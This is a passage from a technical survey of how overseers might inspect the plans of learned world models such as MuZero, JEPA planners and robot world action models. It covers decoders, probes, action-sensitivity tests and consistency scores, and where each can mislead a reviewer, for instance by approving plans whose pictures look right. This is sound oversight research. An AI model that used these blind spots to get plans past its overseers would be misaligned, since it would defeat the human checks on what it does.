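| 3 | −1 + 10 = 9 | 0 | None | Broken | Intact |

MuZero's loss compares the model's predictions only with the three middle columns, which are identical for both routes. A model can therefore use the same latent state for "one step down the hall, vase broken" and "one step into the side room, vase intact" and still have zero error on every reward, value and move in the table.

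If the two latent states are equal, $s_{\text{hall}}=s_{\text{side}}$, any decoder $d$ gives $d(s_{\text{hall}})=d(s_{\text{side}})$, so a better decoder or more training data for it wouldn't help. A probe fails for the same reason. If developers train the decoder to minimise squared error and 90% of the recorded trips used the side room, it draws something close to an intact vase for both routes. Another model that reads the current image and the planned moves could still predict the accident, because the actions differ. An overseer who sees the vase in the live camera image might predict it too, but neither would be reading MuZero's prediction.

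The loss allows this merger but doesn't require it, since a model that keeps the two routes apart also has zero error. A large network may keep a lot of information it doesn't need. In one small experiment, described below, MuZero's latent states preserved most of the true state even though the model wasn't trained to do this. An overseer therefore has to test whether a model has merged the routes.

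Developers can also prevent the merger by adding the function "1 if the vase is intact, otherwise 0" to $\mathcal V$, so that a value-equivalent model has to predict the vase's condition. Training an auxiliary head on the vase has much the same effect. Both methods require someone to think of the vase beforehand, whereas a reconstruction loss would cover it automatically if it takes up enough pixels to affect the loss appreciably.

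### Decoding MuZero's predictions

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added such a loss by training MuZero together with a decoder on the board games 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the Atari games, they gave the decoder's loss 25 times the weight it had in the board games, and added a second loss that pulls predicted latent states towards the ones the representation network computes from real frames. They then compared decoded and real observations after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps.

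At step 0, where the latent state comes directly from the real observation, the decoded Go board was accurate, but the Gomoku board had a few blurry stones in the wrong places. Predictions for both games stayed about as accurate for a few steps but were blurry by step 20. Errors in the Atari frames increased as the model predicted further ahead, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the decoded picture had no ball, even at step 0. Ms. Pacman's moving figures were unclear, and Pong's ball was visible but blurred.

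The missing ball illustrates the decoding gap. The agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without responding to the ball's movement. Its latent state must therefore contain something about the ball that the decoder didn't turn into a picture, perhaps only in a form such as "move left now". Guei and colleagues didn't fit a probe to find out. An overseer watching the decoded frames would not have seen the ball, the most important object in the game.

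Guei and colleagues suspect that some of the decline occurred because training covered only five predicted steps. They reduced each frame to a point on a plane and drew whole games as paths. In the board games, the predicted path stayed close to the real one even when the model predicted the entire game from its first position. In the Atari games, only predictions five steps ahead stayed close.

Adding the decoder had little consistent effect on playing strength.

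| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight. But when Guei and colleagues tried eight combinations of loss weights in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the decoder may not have caused the lead. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) also added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same.

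This is encouraging, because developers could make the model more inspectable with little loss in performance. But picture quality was also nearly unrelated to quality of play. Of the eight combinations in Breakout, the highest score, 384, came from one with the lowest decoder-loss weight, at which the pictures were mostly wrong. We therefore can't infer from good play that the pictures are right, or from bad pictures that the agent is about to make a mistake.

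### Why the search survives wrong predictions

Guei and colleagues also decoded a search tree in Gomoku and found some impossible positions. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, which is a useful warning sign, though predictions further ahead are blurry too. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so the impossible positions did little harm.

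One explanation for MuZero's strength is that its search averages many values. In Go, the model overestimates some positions and underestimates others, and the average over a sequence of positions was much more accurate than single estimates. Averaging has limits, since with thousands of simulations, play kept improving in Go and Gomoku but got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

An overseer can't easily use predictions like these to judge a move. If a hundred predicted positions contribute to a move, the move can be good even though many of them are wrong, so finding one impossible or sensible board in the tree is a poor basis for rejecting or approving it.

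### Encoded and predicted states can diverge

Someone fitting a probe to MuZero would probably train it on latent states encoded from real observations, because the facts about those are known. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason why the probe might then misread a rollout. The researchers trained MuZero with a four-number latent state on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They plotted one successful run in two ways, by encoding every real state and by encoding only the first and predicting the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but they went through completely different regions of the latent space, and repeated experiments gave the same result.

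MuZero's loss does not require predicted states to match encoded ones. It only requires the right rewards, values and moves from both, so two different lists of numbers can stand for the same position. A "door locked" probe that is 95% accurate on encoded states might therefore be no better than guessing on predicted states, which are the ones a planner scores.

More encouragingly, the same plots show that the encoded states preserved most of the car's position and speed, although MuZero had learned only from reward. The states also grouped together positions that the car could move between quickly.

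De Vries and colleagues tried to keep predicted states close to encoded ones in two ways, with a penalty on the distance between them and with a decoder. Both methods brought the states closer together and sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with frequent rewards. When the agent saw the real state only at every tenth step, all versions still solved MountainCar. One version with the distance penalty solved it with no new observation for 200 steps, though each version had only one run. The predictions were evidently good enough to act on even where they had drifted away from the encoded states, so the drift is mainly a problem for people who want to read them.

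### Unfamiliar plans

An overseer who doubts a plan may want to know what would happen if the agent acted differently. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's model predicts such alternatives least reliably. They trained 80 agents on CartPole, a moon-landing game and Breakout, and measured the gap between the model's predicted total reward for a sequence of actions and the true total.

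For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. MuZero thus didn't achieve value equivalence even for the policy that produced its training data. He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the game, and found that the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In CartPole and the moon-landing game, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

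The search avoids most of this trouble because it rarely considers unlikely moves. At each position, it tries the move with the highest

$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $\pi(a)$ is the policy network's probability for it (the policy prior), $N$ is the number of simulations through this position, $n(a)$ is the number that tried this move, and $c$ is about 1.25. After 50 simulations, an untried move gets a bonus of 4.4 if the policy prior is 0.5, but only 0.09 if it is 0.01.

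He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities, so the search explored freely, and estimated values by rolling the model forward. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in CartPole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model. They conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it where the model is accurate. This resembles the earlier remedy of taking plans only from a trusted source.

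So the tree contains few real alternatives for an overseer to look at. If the overseer asks about an unusual option, such as waiting ten seconds or turning back, the model will predict a result, but the prediction may be badly wrong.

### Whether the search decides the action

MuZero computes its predictions before it acts and chooses its move by search. But its policy network has learned to imitate the search and might have chosen the same move without it. Hamrick and colleagues measured what each use of search contributes. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. On their scale, 0% is the performance of a randomly initialised policy and 100% is that of the full agent.

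| Where the agent uses deeper search | Median strength |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (only one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from search during training. In a separate comparison, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points over no search and was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. Using a perfect simulator for test-time search raised performance by only about 2 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, and suggested that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

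The agents in He and colleagues' study performed substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Their policy networks may have had more left to learn, and the benefit may have come from the value network, which the search also uses. The two sets of results suggest that search matters less once the policy is good at a familiar task.

If search adds little, the rollouts are often not the reason for the action, even in an agent that plans before every move. An overseer could approve a rollout that had no influence, while the move came from the policy network, possibly through internal planning like that in some networks that play Sokoban. Developers can't tell from scores how often this happens, because two agents can reach the same score with different moves. They could measure it by recording, for each decision, the policy network's preferred move and the move chosen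 after search. When the two differ, search changed the action and its predictions are worth inspecting. Rejecting a move works in either case, since the system can fall back on another branch of the tree.

Developers might also drop the search at test time. Hamrick and colleagues suggest this may be sensible in many standard environments, because the search takes a lot of computing for little gain. MuZero would then act as Dreamer does, using a policy trained by planning.

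In Go, by contrast, search makes a large difference, and the predictions do influence the move. Hamrick and colleagues used 150 simulations per move, so an overseer would face a tree of up to 150 predicted positions. The move depends on how the simulations are spread over the whole tree, so showing only the most-visited line would leave out most of the reason for the move.

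## JEPA planners: decoders and probes added after training

LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) as world models for the planner he described in 2022. JEPA training uses neither rewards nor images as targets, so the trained model outputs nothing that a person could look at. Researchers who plan with JEPAs usually train a decoder afterwards, whereas Guei and colleagues trained one along with MuZero to get images from it.

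### Predicting the next latent state

A JEPA's encoder $E$ maps each image to a latent state. Its predictor $P$ predicts the next image's latent state from the current one and the action, and training compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the real next image. Like Dreamer's decoder-free variants, a JEPA needs a safeguard against collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent state.

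LeWorldModel, which Lucas Maes, LeCun and colleagues published in 2026, prevents it with a second term in the loss:

$$\lVert P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),\qquad z_t=E(o_t)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of latent states and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safeguard. SIGReg projects the batch onto many random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a normal distribution. A collapsed batch projects to a single spike in every direction, so it gets a large penalty.

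To set a task, the user supplies an image of the desired result. The encoder turns this into a goal latent $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to it:

$$a_{1:H}^*=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$$

The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this 30 times. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) counts 45,000 predictions for a five-step plan. Each candidate sequence gets one score, the distance between two lists of 192 numbers.

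According to *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2 becomes a planner in two stages, pretraining on video and then adding prediction conditioned on actions. Its encoder therefore learns what to keep from an image before training includes any robot's actions.

While a value-equivalent model such as MuZero's can drop whatever doesn't affect the reward, a JEPA can drop whatever is hard to predict or adds little to the prediction error. In the experiments below, this sometimes includes the object the planner is supposed to move.

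### Fitting a decoder to a finished model

To turn latent states into images, researchers freeze the model, encode the frames of a dataset, and train a separate decoder to reconstruct each frame from its latent state. Bansal and colleagues did this for two simulated tasks. In TwoRooms, an agent must go through a doorway to reach a target. In PushT, it must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

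They report two standard scores, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR expresses the average pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and equals $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error if brightness runs from 0 to 1. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and is 1 for identical images. On episodes held back from training, the TwoRooms decoder had an SSIM of 0.9991 and a PSNR of 54.8 dB, which means a typical pixel error of about 0.2% of the brightness range.

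These scores make any decoder look better than it is when most of the picture never changes. In TwoRooms, drawing the average frame every time would already score about 27 dB, so Bansal and colleagues compare each decoder with that baseline. The TwoRooms decoder's squared error was 324 times smaller than the baseline's, but the PushT decoder's was only 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames. On randomly selected frames from the original data, the PushT decoder's error was 7.1 times smaller, probably because it had trained on nearly identical neighbours of the test frames. Bansal and colleagues warn that the PushT decoder is accurate enough to locate the block and the pusher, but not accurate enough for blur in its images to count as evidence about the world model.

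To separate the decoder's errors from the world model's, they compare three rows of images: the real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. They attribute any difference between the first two rows to the decoder, and any further difference in the rollout to the world model. This control is useful, but it can misattribute errors. If the encoder drops information, the reconstructed frame will also differ from the real one, and no decoder could restore what was lost. Like Dreamer's decoder, this one was trained only on encoded frames, so it may draw a predicted state badly even when that state is close enough for planning.

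In the TwoRooms example, the re-encoded frames matched the real ones throughout, but the rollout was accurate for only the first of five blocks of actions. The figure's caption describes the imagined agent as stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent passes through the doorway, whereas the main text describes a predictor that wrongly crosses walls. The real agent finished inside the target area, so an overseer who saw the imagined agent stuck at the wall might have rejected a plan that worked.

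The LePlanner controller replaces LeWorldModel's long search with a trained network. The network proposes a plan, receives its predicted consequences and revises the plan three times, which takes 20 predictions. Bansal and colleagues first trained it to reach the goal by the end of a plan made of five blocks of actions. In the model's predictions, each plan came closest to the goal in its last block, even when the goal was one block away. When the controller replanned after every block, each new plan reset the deadline. In 50 PushT episodes, it succeeded 88% of the time when it carried out whole plans and 52% when it replanned after every block.

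Decoded final frames would have shown the block near its target in plan after plan, so an overseer could have approved every plan and the task would still have failed. Bansal and colleagues fixed the problem by training the controller to reach the goal at the time it had occurred in the recording, and success with constant replanning rose to 94%.

### Good pictures and failed control

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a second, coarser planner on top of LeWorldModel. The coarser planner searches for intermediate targets, or subgoals, and LeWorldModel's own planner then works towards the first of them. On PushT tasks with the goal 50 steps ahead, the two-level planner succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the original planner.

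The decoded predictions did not reveal this. The decoder reconstructed future frames with a PSNR of 36.89 dB from their encoded states, and with a PSNR of 33.08 dB and an SSIM of 0.9834 from the states forecast by the new predictor. Caselli and colleagues conclude that the latent states still hold visual information and that the problem is more likely in the planning.

The mismatch arises partly because these scores come from recorded action sequences, while the planner searches for its own. In a separate test with two subgoals, Caselli and colleagues measured how far predicted states were from the real future states.

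| Source of the actions | Error at first subgoal | Error at second subgoal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search had found actions whose final prediction was almost perfect but whose intermediate state was useless as a target. This is another example of the Goodhart effect. Replacing the planner's subgoals with real future states raised success to 73.3%, so the lower planner could follow good subgoals.

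The decoder's training probably also raised its score. Caselli and colleagues trained it partly on predicted states, using the frame that actually followed as the target. This can teach the decoder to compensate for the predictor's regular mistakes. For example, if the predictor tends to put the block slightly too far left, and predicted states differ recognisably from encoded ones, the decoder can learn to draw the block in the right place. The planner would still measure the distance to the goal from the uncorrected state.

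Decoding the planner's chosen subgoals gave more informative pictures, in which the subgoals looked diffuse and poorly localised. Restricting the search to actions close to those in the recordings made the subgoals sharper and raised success to 48.7%. Success rose to 64.0% when the planner also kept its first list of subgoals instead of making new ones along the way.

Blur did signal a bad plan here, despite Bansal and colleagues' warning, but this decoder drew ordinary states sharply, so a blurry picture stood out. On the same scale, its squared error on encoded PushT frames was about a sixth of the error of the PushT decoder in *LePlanner*. The two teams used different test frames, but both decoded LeWorldModel's latent states, so much of the blur in the *LePlanner* pictures probably came from the decoder.

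### Detail that comes from the decoder

A decoder trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of all the training images that share a latent state, $D(z)=\mathbb E[o\mid z]$. If the latent state omits a detail that varies independently of what it encodes, the decoded image is blurred where that detail would appear. If the omitted detail usually accompanies something the latent state does encode, the image can be sharp but wrong.

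Suppose the delivery robot's latent state records whether the corridor light is on but not whether the fire door is open. The door is open in 99% of the recorded frames with the light on, so the decoder draws an open door whenever the light is on, and it scores very well on held-out frames. When a cleaner works in the corridor with the light on and the door shut, the picture still shows the door open.

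A generative decoder samples one plausible image instead of averaging, which can remove even the blur. If the door is open in 60% of the training images that match a latent state, the decoder draws a sharp open door about 60% of the time and a sharp closed door otherwise.

Several controls would expose invented detail:

- Photograph the corridor with all four combinations of light and door, then encode and decode each photograph. If the door in the picture follows the light, the decoder is supplying it.
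- Compare the latent states of two frames that differ only in the door. If they are the same, no picture drawn from them is evidence about the door.
- Draw the same state several times with a generative decoder, or with several decoders trained on different recordings. Details that change between the pictures probably don't come from the latent state.
- Test on whole episodes that the decoder has never trained on, and on plans that the planner itself chose. Don't train the decoder to turn predictions into the correct future frames.

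The first two controls require someone to suspect the door. The others don't, but they wouldn't detect a bias common to all the recordings.

### Probes for positions and speeds

A probe doesn't have to redraw the image, so it can test for a fact that takes up very few pixels as easily as one that takes up many. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues stack several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. They train small two-layer networks on the frozen latent states at each level to read the positions, orientations and speeds of objects and robot parts in simulated tasks. They divide each probe's error by the error of always guessing the average, so a score near 0 means an accurate reading and a score near 1 means the probe does little better than that guess. They don't probe for contact, such as whether a gripper is touching a cube, although contact matters a great deal when a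 robot pushes or picks things up.

In a maze task with a four-legged robot, probes could read the robot's position accurately at all four levels, but its body pose became harder to read at the higher ones. In a task with four rooms, the model kept the position of the dot it controls at every level but gradually lost that of a second dot, which moves on its own and sometimes jumps to a random place. The second dot also fades from the decoded pictures as the level rises. Zhang and colleagues explain that training encourages each level to keep what it can predict at its own timescale. PushT and the cube task, where everything changes at similar speeds, showed little of this selective loss.

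Dropping detail may have helped the planner. In the maze, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, partly because the planner measured the distance to the goal in a more abstract latent state. But a person crossing the lobby is more like the wandering dot than the walls, so the level that produces the longest-range plan is the most likely to leave them out. That is also the plan an overseer would most like to check.

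The latent state lost more information when the training data were real recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on DROID, a collection of videos of people remotely operating robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects change between recordings. An encoder can satisfy both parts of the loss by giving each recording its own list of numbers and repeating that list for every frame. Prediction is then perfect because the next state always equals the current one, and the SIGReg penalty stays low as long as the lists are normally distributed across recordings. The resulting latent state identifies the room but omits the robot. LeWorldModel's plans on DROID scored no better than not moving the arm until Zhang and colleagues added a loss that required the model to predict the action from two consecutive states.

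### A latent state that hardly responded to actions

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a much simpler setting. In their SLIM benchmark, a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel solves 98% of PushT tasks but succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. Random actions change 0.64% of the frame per prediction step in PushT and 0.37% in SLIM. Because so little of the frame changes, the encoder can leave out the disc and the objects with almost no increase in prediction error.

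To test this, Strohm and colleagues gave the predictor 32 random actions from the same starting state $z$ and computed

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\hat z^{(k)}\big]}{\operatorname{mean}_k\lVert\hat z^{(k)}-z\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat z^{(k)}$ is the prediction for the $k$-th action. The top measures how much the predictions differ from one another, and the bottom how far they move from the start. If the actions make no difference, the ratio is zero.

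An inverse-dynamics head, used only during training, repaired the model. This small network has to recover the action from two consecutive latent states.

| Measure on SLIM | LeWorldModel | With the inverse-dynamics head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity to actions | 0.0004 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Probe's error for the disc's position (165 pixels for a constant guess) | 163 pixels | 8.5 pixels |
| Error of a ten-step rollout, relative to real motion per step | 12.4 | 1.6–1.7 |
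| Tasks solved | 0.3% | 34.8% |

Shuffling the actions, so that the head trained on the wrong ones, left success at 0.2%. The improvement therefore came from the information in the actions, not from the extra network.

A decoder fitted to the original model would have drawn nearly the same future for every plan, so an overseer comparing a good plan with a bad one would have found no difference. The sensitivity test detects this problem without labels, a decoder or access to the environment. It can identify models that will fail at planning, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model will plan well. Across 28 configurations, every model with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan, while success rates above that level ranged from 1% to 83%.

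Several other 2026 models, including Delta-JEPA, use an inverse-dynamics objective in place of SIGReg, according to Strohm and colleagues. The method needs no extra labeling because recordings normally include the actions. But it directly preserves only information that helps identify the action. Strohm and colleagues note that the objects in SLIM also became readable, although the loss didn't guarantee this, and that another team found the method failed for the orientation of PushT's block, which actions barely change.

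### Heads for named quantities

Developers who know what matters can train an auxiliary head to predict it. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, tried this on a task where the planner has to steer a ball to a target without hitting a second ball that bounces around by itself.

LeWorldModel didn't collapse on this task, but its latent states tracked the free ball instead of the controlled one. Zhu and colleagues compared the distance between the latent states of pairs of frames with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two distances always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.40 for the free ball and −0.0008 for the controlled ball. The planner was therefore minimising a distance that hardly depended on the ball it was moving.

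Their head has to recover each object's position and size from the latent state. Identical balls complicate this, because the model has no reason to call one of them "ball 1". Adding the positions together removes the order but loses too much. Balls at 2 and 8 have the same sum as two balls at 5. Zhu and colleagues add up waves instead:

$$y=\sum_i\big[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\big]$$

where $b_i$ holds the position and size of object $i$ and $W$ is a fixed set of frequencies. At a frequency of 0.5, the cosines for balls at 2 and 8 add up to about −0.11, while those for two balls at 5 add up to about −1.60. With enough frequencies, different arrangements almost always get different targets.

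With the head, success on the shortest version of the task rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43, while the free ball's fell from 0.42 to 0.33, so even among facts that the head covers, encoding one better can leave less room for another. The labels came from the simulator. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real robot, but they suggest that an object detector could supply the labels there.

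They normally discard the head after training, but note that developers can keep it and apply it to predicted states, for example to penalise plans that lead to a collision. An overseer could read the same output, in which case the head's errors on predicted states matter more than its errors on real frames.

Reading a model through many separate predictions is an older idea than JEPAs. In 2011, Richard Sutton and colleagues described a robot system called Horde, in which a large number of small learners run side by side and each answers one predictive question or pursues one goal. They expressed each question as a general value function:

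$$v(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\gamma(S_j)\Big)\,c(S_k)\ \Big|\ S_0=s\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the quantity to add up, $\gamma$ determines when to stop adding, and $\pi$ is the assumed behaviour. An ordinary value function is the special case where $c$ is the agent's reward and $\pi$ is its own policy. To ask how long the delivery robot could drive straight before bumping into something, we set $\pi$ to "drive straight", $c$ to 1 at every step, and $\gamma$ to 0 when the bumper registers contact and 1 otherwise.

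Such a prediction covers a long stretch of time without a rollout, and the robot can check it against its own sensors by continuing to drive. An overseer could look at a panel of these numbers instead of a video. But the learners need a sensor signal to train on, so, as with the SmartVault, a question about the diamond would really be a question about what the camera shows.

### Facts that nobody thought to ask about

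Recovering a fact from the latent states with a probe or decoder shows that the states contain the fact, but not that the planner uses it. Testing for use requires changing the latent state and observing which action the planner chooses, as researchers have done with networks that play Sokoban.

A failed reading is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the test may miss a fact that the latent state contains. In Zhu and colleagues' results on Reacher, a simulated arm task, the correlation between latent and physical distances was only about 0.01, yet LeWorldModel succeeded 84.8% of the time. The distance between two latent states depends on all 192 of their numbers, so a position stored in a few of them can be usable and still barely affect the correlation. A trained probe would be a fairer test, but one that is too simple can also miss a fact.

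Neither result helps with a question nobody has asked, such as whether the floor is wet. Adding more probes helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of 50 probes wrongly flags 1% of harmless plans, independently of the others, about 40% of harmless plans will be flagged at least once. A person looking at a decoded picture can notice a puddle without having planned to look for one, provided that the latent state contains the puddle and the decoder draws it.

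Other checks don't need a named fact. The action-sensitivity test is one, though it concerns the model as a whole. To check single plans, developers could adapt a component of LePlanner that scores how unlikely each block of actions would be in the recordings, given the latent state. Its threshold is the score that only 5% of recorded blocks exceed. When Bansal and colleagues trained an early version of the controller without the penalty for exceeding this threshold, the share of planned blocks above it rose from 18.7% to 65.2%. Success hardly changed, at 50% compared with 52%, so developers could not have detected from the success rate alone that the plans had become so unusual.

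An overseer could ask to see only the plans that exceed such a threshold. That would catch unusual actions, but driving straight ahead is routine for a delivery robot. If the latent state leaves out a person standing in front of the robot, the plan to drive ahead would not exceed the threshold either.

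## World action models: robots that generate video of their next moves

A world action model (WAM) is a robot controller that predicts the robot's next actions and the camera images that should follow. Many WAMs build on video generators, which already have a decoder, so developers don't need to add one afterwards as they do for JEPA planners. Before the arm moves, an overseer could watch a short predicted clip of the gripper closing on a cup. But approving the clip amounts to approving the movement only if the two are properly linked.

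### Two designs

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, distinguish two kinds of WAM. An inverse-dynamics WAM generates the video first and then infers the actions that would produce it:

$$p(o,a\mid h)=p(o\mid h)\;p(a\mid o,h)$$

Here $o$ stands for the future images, $a$ for the future actions, and $h$ for the robot's inputs, which are past images, its joint readings and the instruction. A joint-prediction WAM generates images and actions together by sampling directly from $p(o,a\mid h)$. Ruan and colleagues use LingBot-VA as their example of inverse dynamics and Cosmos-Policy as their example of joint prediction.

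The equation holds for any joint distribution, so perfect models of the two kinds would behave identically. Real models differ in which outputs they compute from which others, and this affects whether the video causes the action.

Suppose a robot is told to "pick up a cup" when there is one cup on the left and another on the right. An inverse-dynamics WAM generates a video of the gripper reaching for the left cup, then computes the actions from that video. The video is therefore a cause of the action, and if somebody swapped in a video of the gripper reaching for the right cup, the arm should go right, unless the network mostly ignores the video and relies on the current image, which it also receives.

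But the network generates the video before any actions exist, so the clip is closer to a picture of the goal and doesn't predict what the actions will do. If the inferred grip is too weak, the clip will still show the cup in the air. An overseer who approves the clip has approved an intended result, and the design doesn't guarantee that the actions will achieve it.

In a joint-prediction WAM, the video and the actions can influence each other while the model generates them. They can also agree without any such influence, because both come from the same internal numbers. If those numbers already encode a reach for the left cup, the video and the arm will both go left, and swapping in a video of the right cup might not change the arm's movement. According to Ruan and colleagues, DreamZero learns by joint prediction but implicitly relies on inverse dynamics when it runs.

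A WAM of either design can generate one future and act on it without comparing alternatives. Some versions generate several futures and pick one. Cosmos-Policy can estimate the value of each predicted future and choose the one with the highest estimate. Its predictions then affect which actions it selects, even if the video had no influence on the actions generated alongside it.

Rejecting a video may not produce a different one. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, gave an inverse-dynamics WAM the same image and random seed twice, once with the task instruction and once with an empty one. The network attended to nearly the same parts of its input both times, and they conclude that it largely ignores the instruction. To make corrections count, they exaggerate the instruction's effect while the video takes shape:

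$$\hat v=v(\varnothing)+\gamma\,[\,v(\ell)-v(\varnothing)\,]$$

Here $v(\ell)$ is the network's output with instruction $\ell$, $v(\varnothing)$ is its output without one, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the instruction affects the video. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary output, and larger values strengthen the effect. Without something like this, an overseer's typed instruction, such as "use the other cup", may not change the video.

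### Comparing the video with what happened

Ruan and colleagues measure how well a WAM's predicted images match the real ones after the robot carries out the predicted actions. They call this action-state consistency:

$$c_t=\exp\big(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta},\hat o_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

Here $\hat o_{t+\Delta}$ is the predicted observation $\Delta$ steps ahead, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the real one, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between their latent states. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value they use, the score is 1 when $d=0$, 0.90 when $d=1$ and 0.61 when $d=5$. Because some tasks are harder to predict than others, they compare each run with the average for its task.

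Successful runs were more consistent on average than failed ones, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy on simulated kitchen tasks and 0.99 for LingBot-VA on simulated two-armed tasks. A simple classifier that used only the consistency score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA.

Those two figures are favorable because they cover only the tasks in which successful runs had higher average consistency than failed ones. On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs scored higher. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to "background collapse", in which the robot stalls, the predicted scene stops moving, and the prediction is accurate because nothing happens. This can occur when the policy behaves as if the task were finished, or when the object leaves the camera's view.

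A test of this explanation measured how much the latent state changed over each prediction interval. Larger changes correlated with lower consistency (−0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA). In failed runs on these reversed tasks, the amount of change dropped sharply as the run went on.

A person might do better than the score here, because they can see that a gripper hanging motionless beside a closed tap isn't getting the task done. Watching doesn't help when the object has left the frame, because the clip then accurately shows only an empty worktop.

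The consistency score also needs the real image, so it can't warn anyone before the robot moves. As a substitute, Ruan and colleagues generate eight candidate futures, average them, and choose the one closest to the average:

$$\bar o=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat o^{(j)}$$

If five candidates show the robot reaching for the left cup and three for the right, the average will lie nearer the left, so the method will probably choose a plan that reaches left. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on the kitchen tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the two-armed ones. The kitchen gain is about eight extra successes in 1,200 trials and could easily be chance. The two-armed gain is 14 in 500 and may also be chance. Comparing candidates also can't expose an error they all share. If the model tends to show weak grasps succeeding, all eight videos may show a weak grasp succeeding, and the method would find no disagreement.

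### Grasps that succeed only on video

An overseer could avoid relying on a WAM's own video by using a separate world model to predict what the WAM's chosen actions would cause. Several 2026 benchmarks test whether video models can make such predictions.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, then compared the video it generated with the real recording. The episodes lasted about two minutes, and roughly 40% of the attempts in them failed. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the predicted video shows it picking the fruit up. They don't report how often this happens.

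They do report how closely the arm and the object each follow their real paths, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the main robot, over the first 30 seconds, the video model IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model they tested scored lower on the object, on every robot and on human hands. This makes sense because the actions specify almost exactly where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on contact, friction and grip. The gap is a problem for inspection because a viewer who sees the arm move exactly as commanded may trust the rest of the clip, where the model is much less accurate.

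The videos also got worse with time. The overall score of the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds, where the other models scored between about 27 and 35. Over complete episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73.5 for following the real paths but 60.3 for getting the physical outcome right.

In a separate study, 119 people chose which of two predictions better matched reality, and their choices agreed with the benchmark's scores 88% to 93% of the time. They had the real recording to compare against, which an overseer reviewing a plan would not have.

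### Optimism bias

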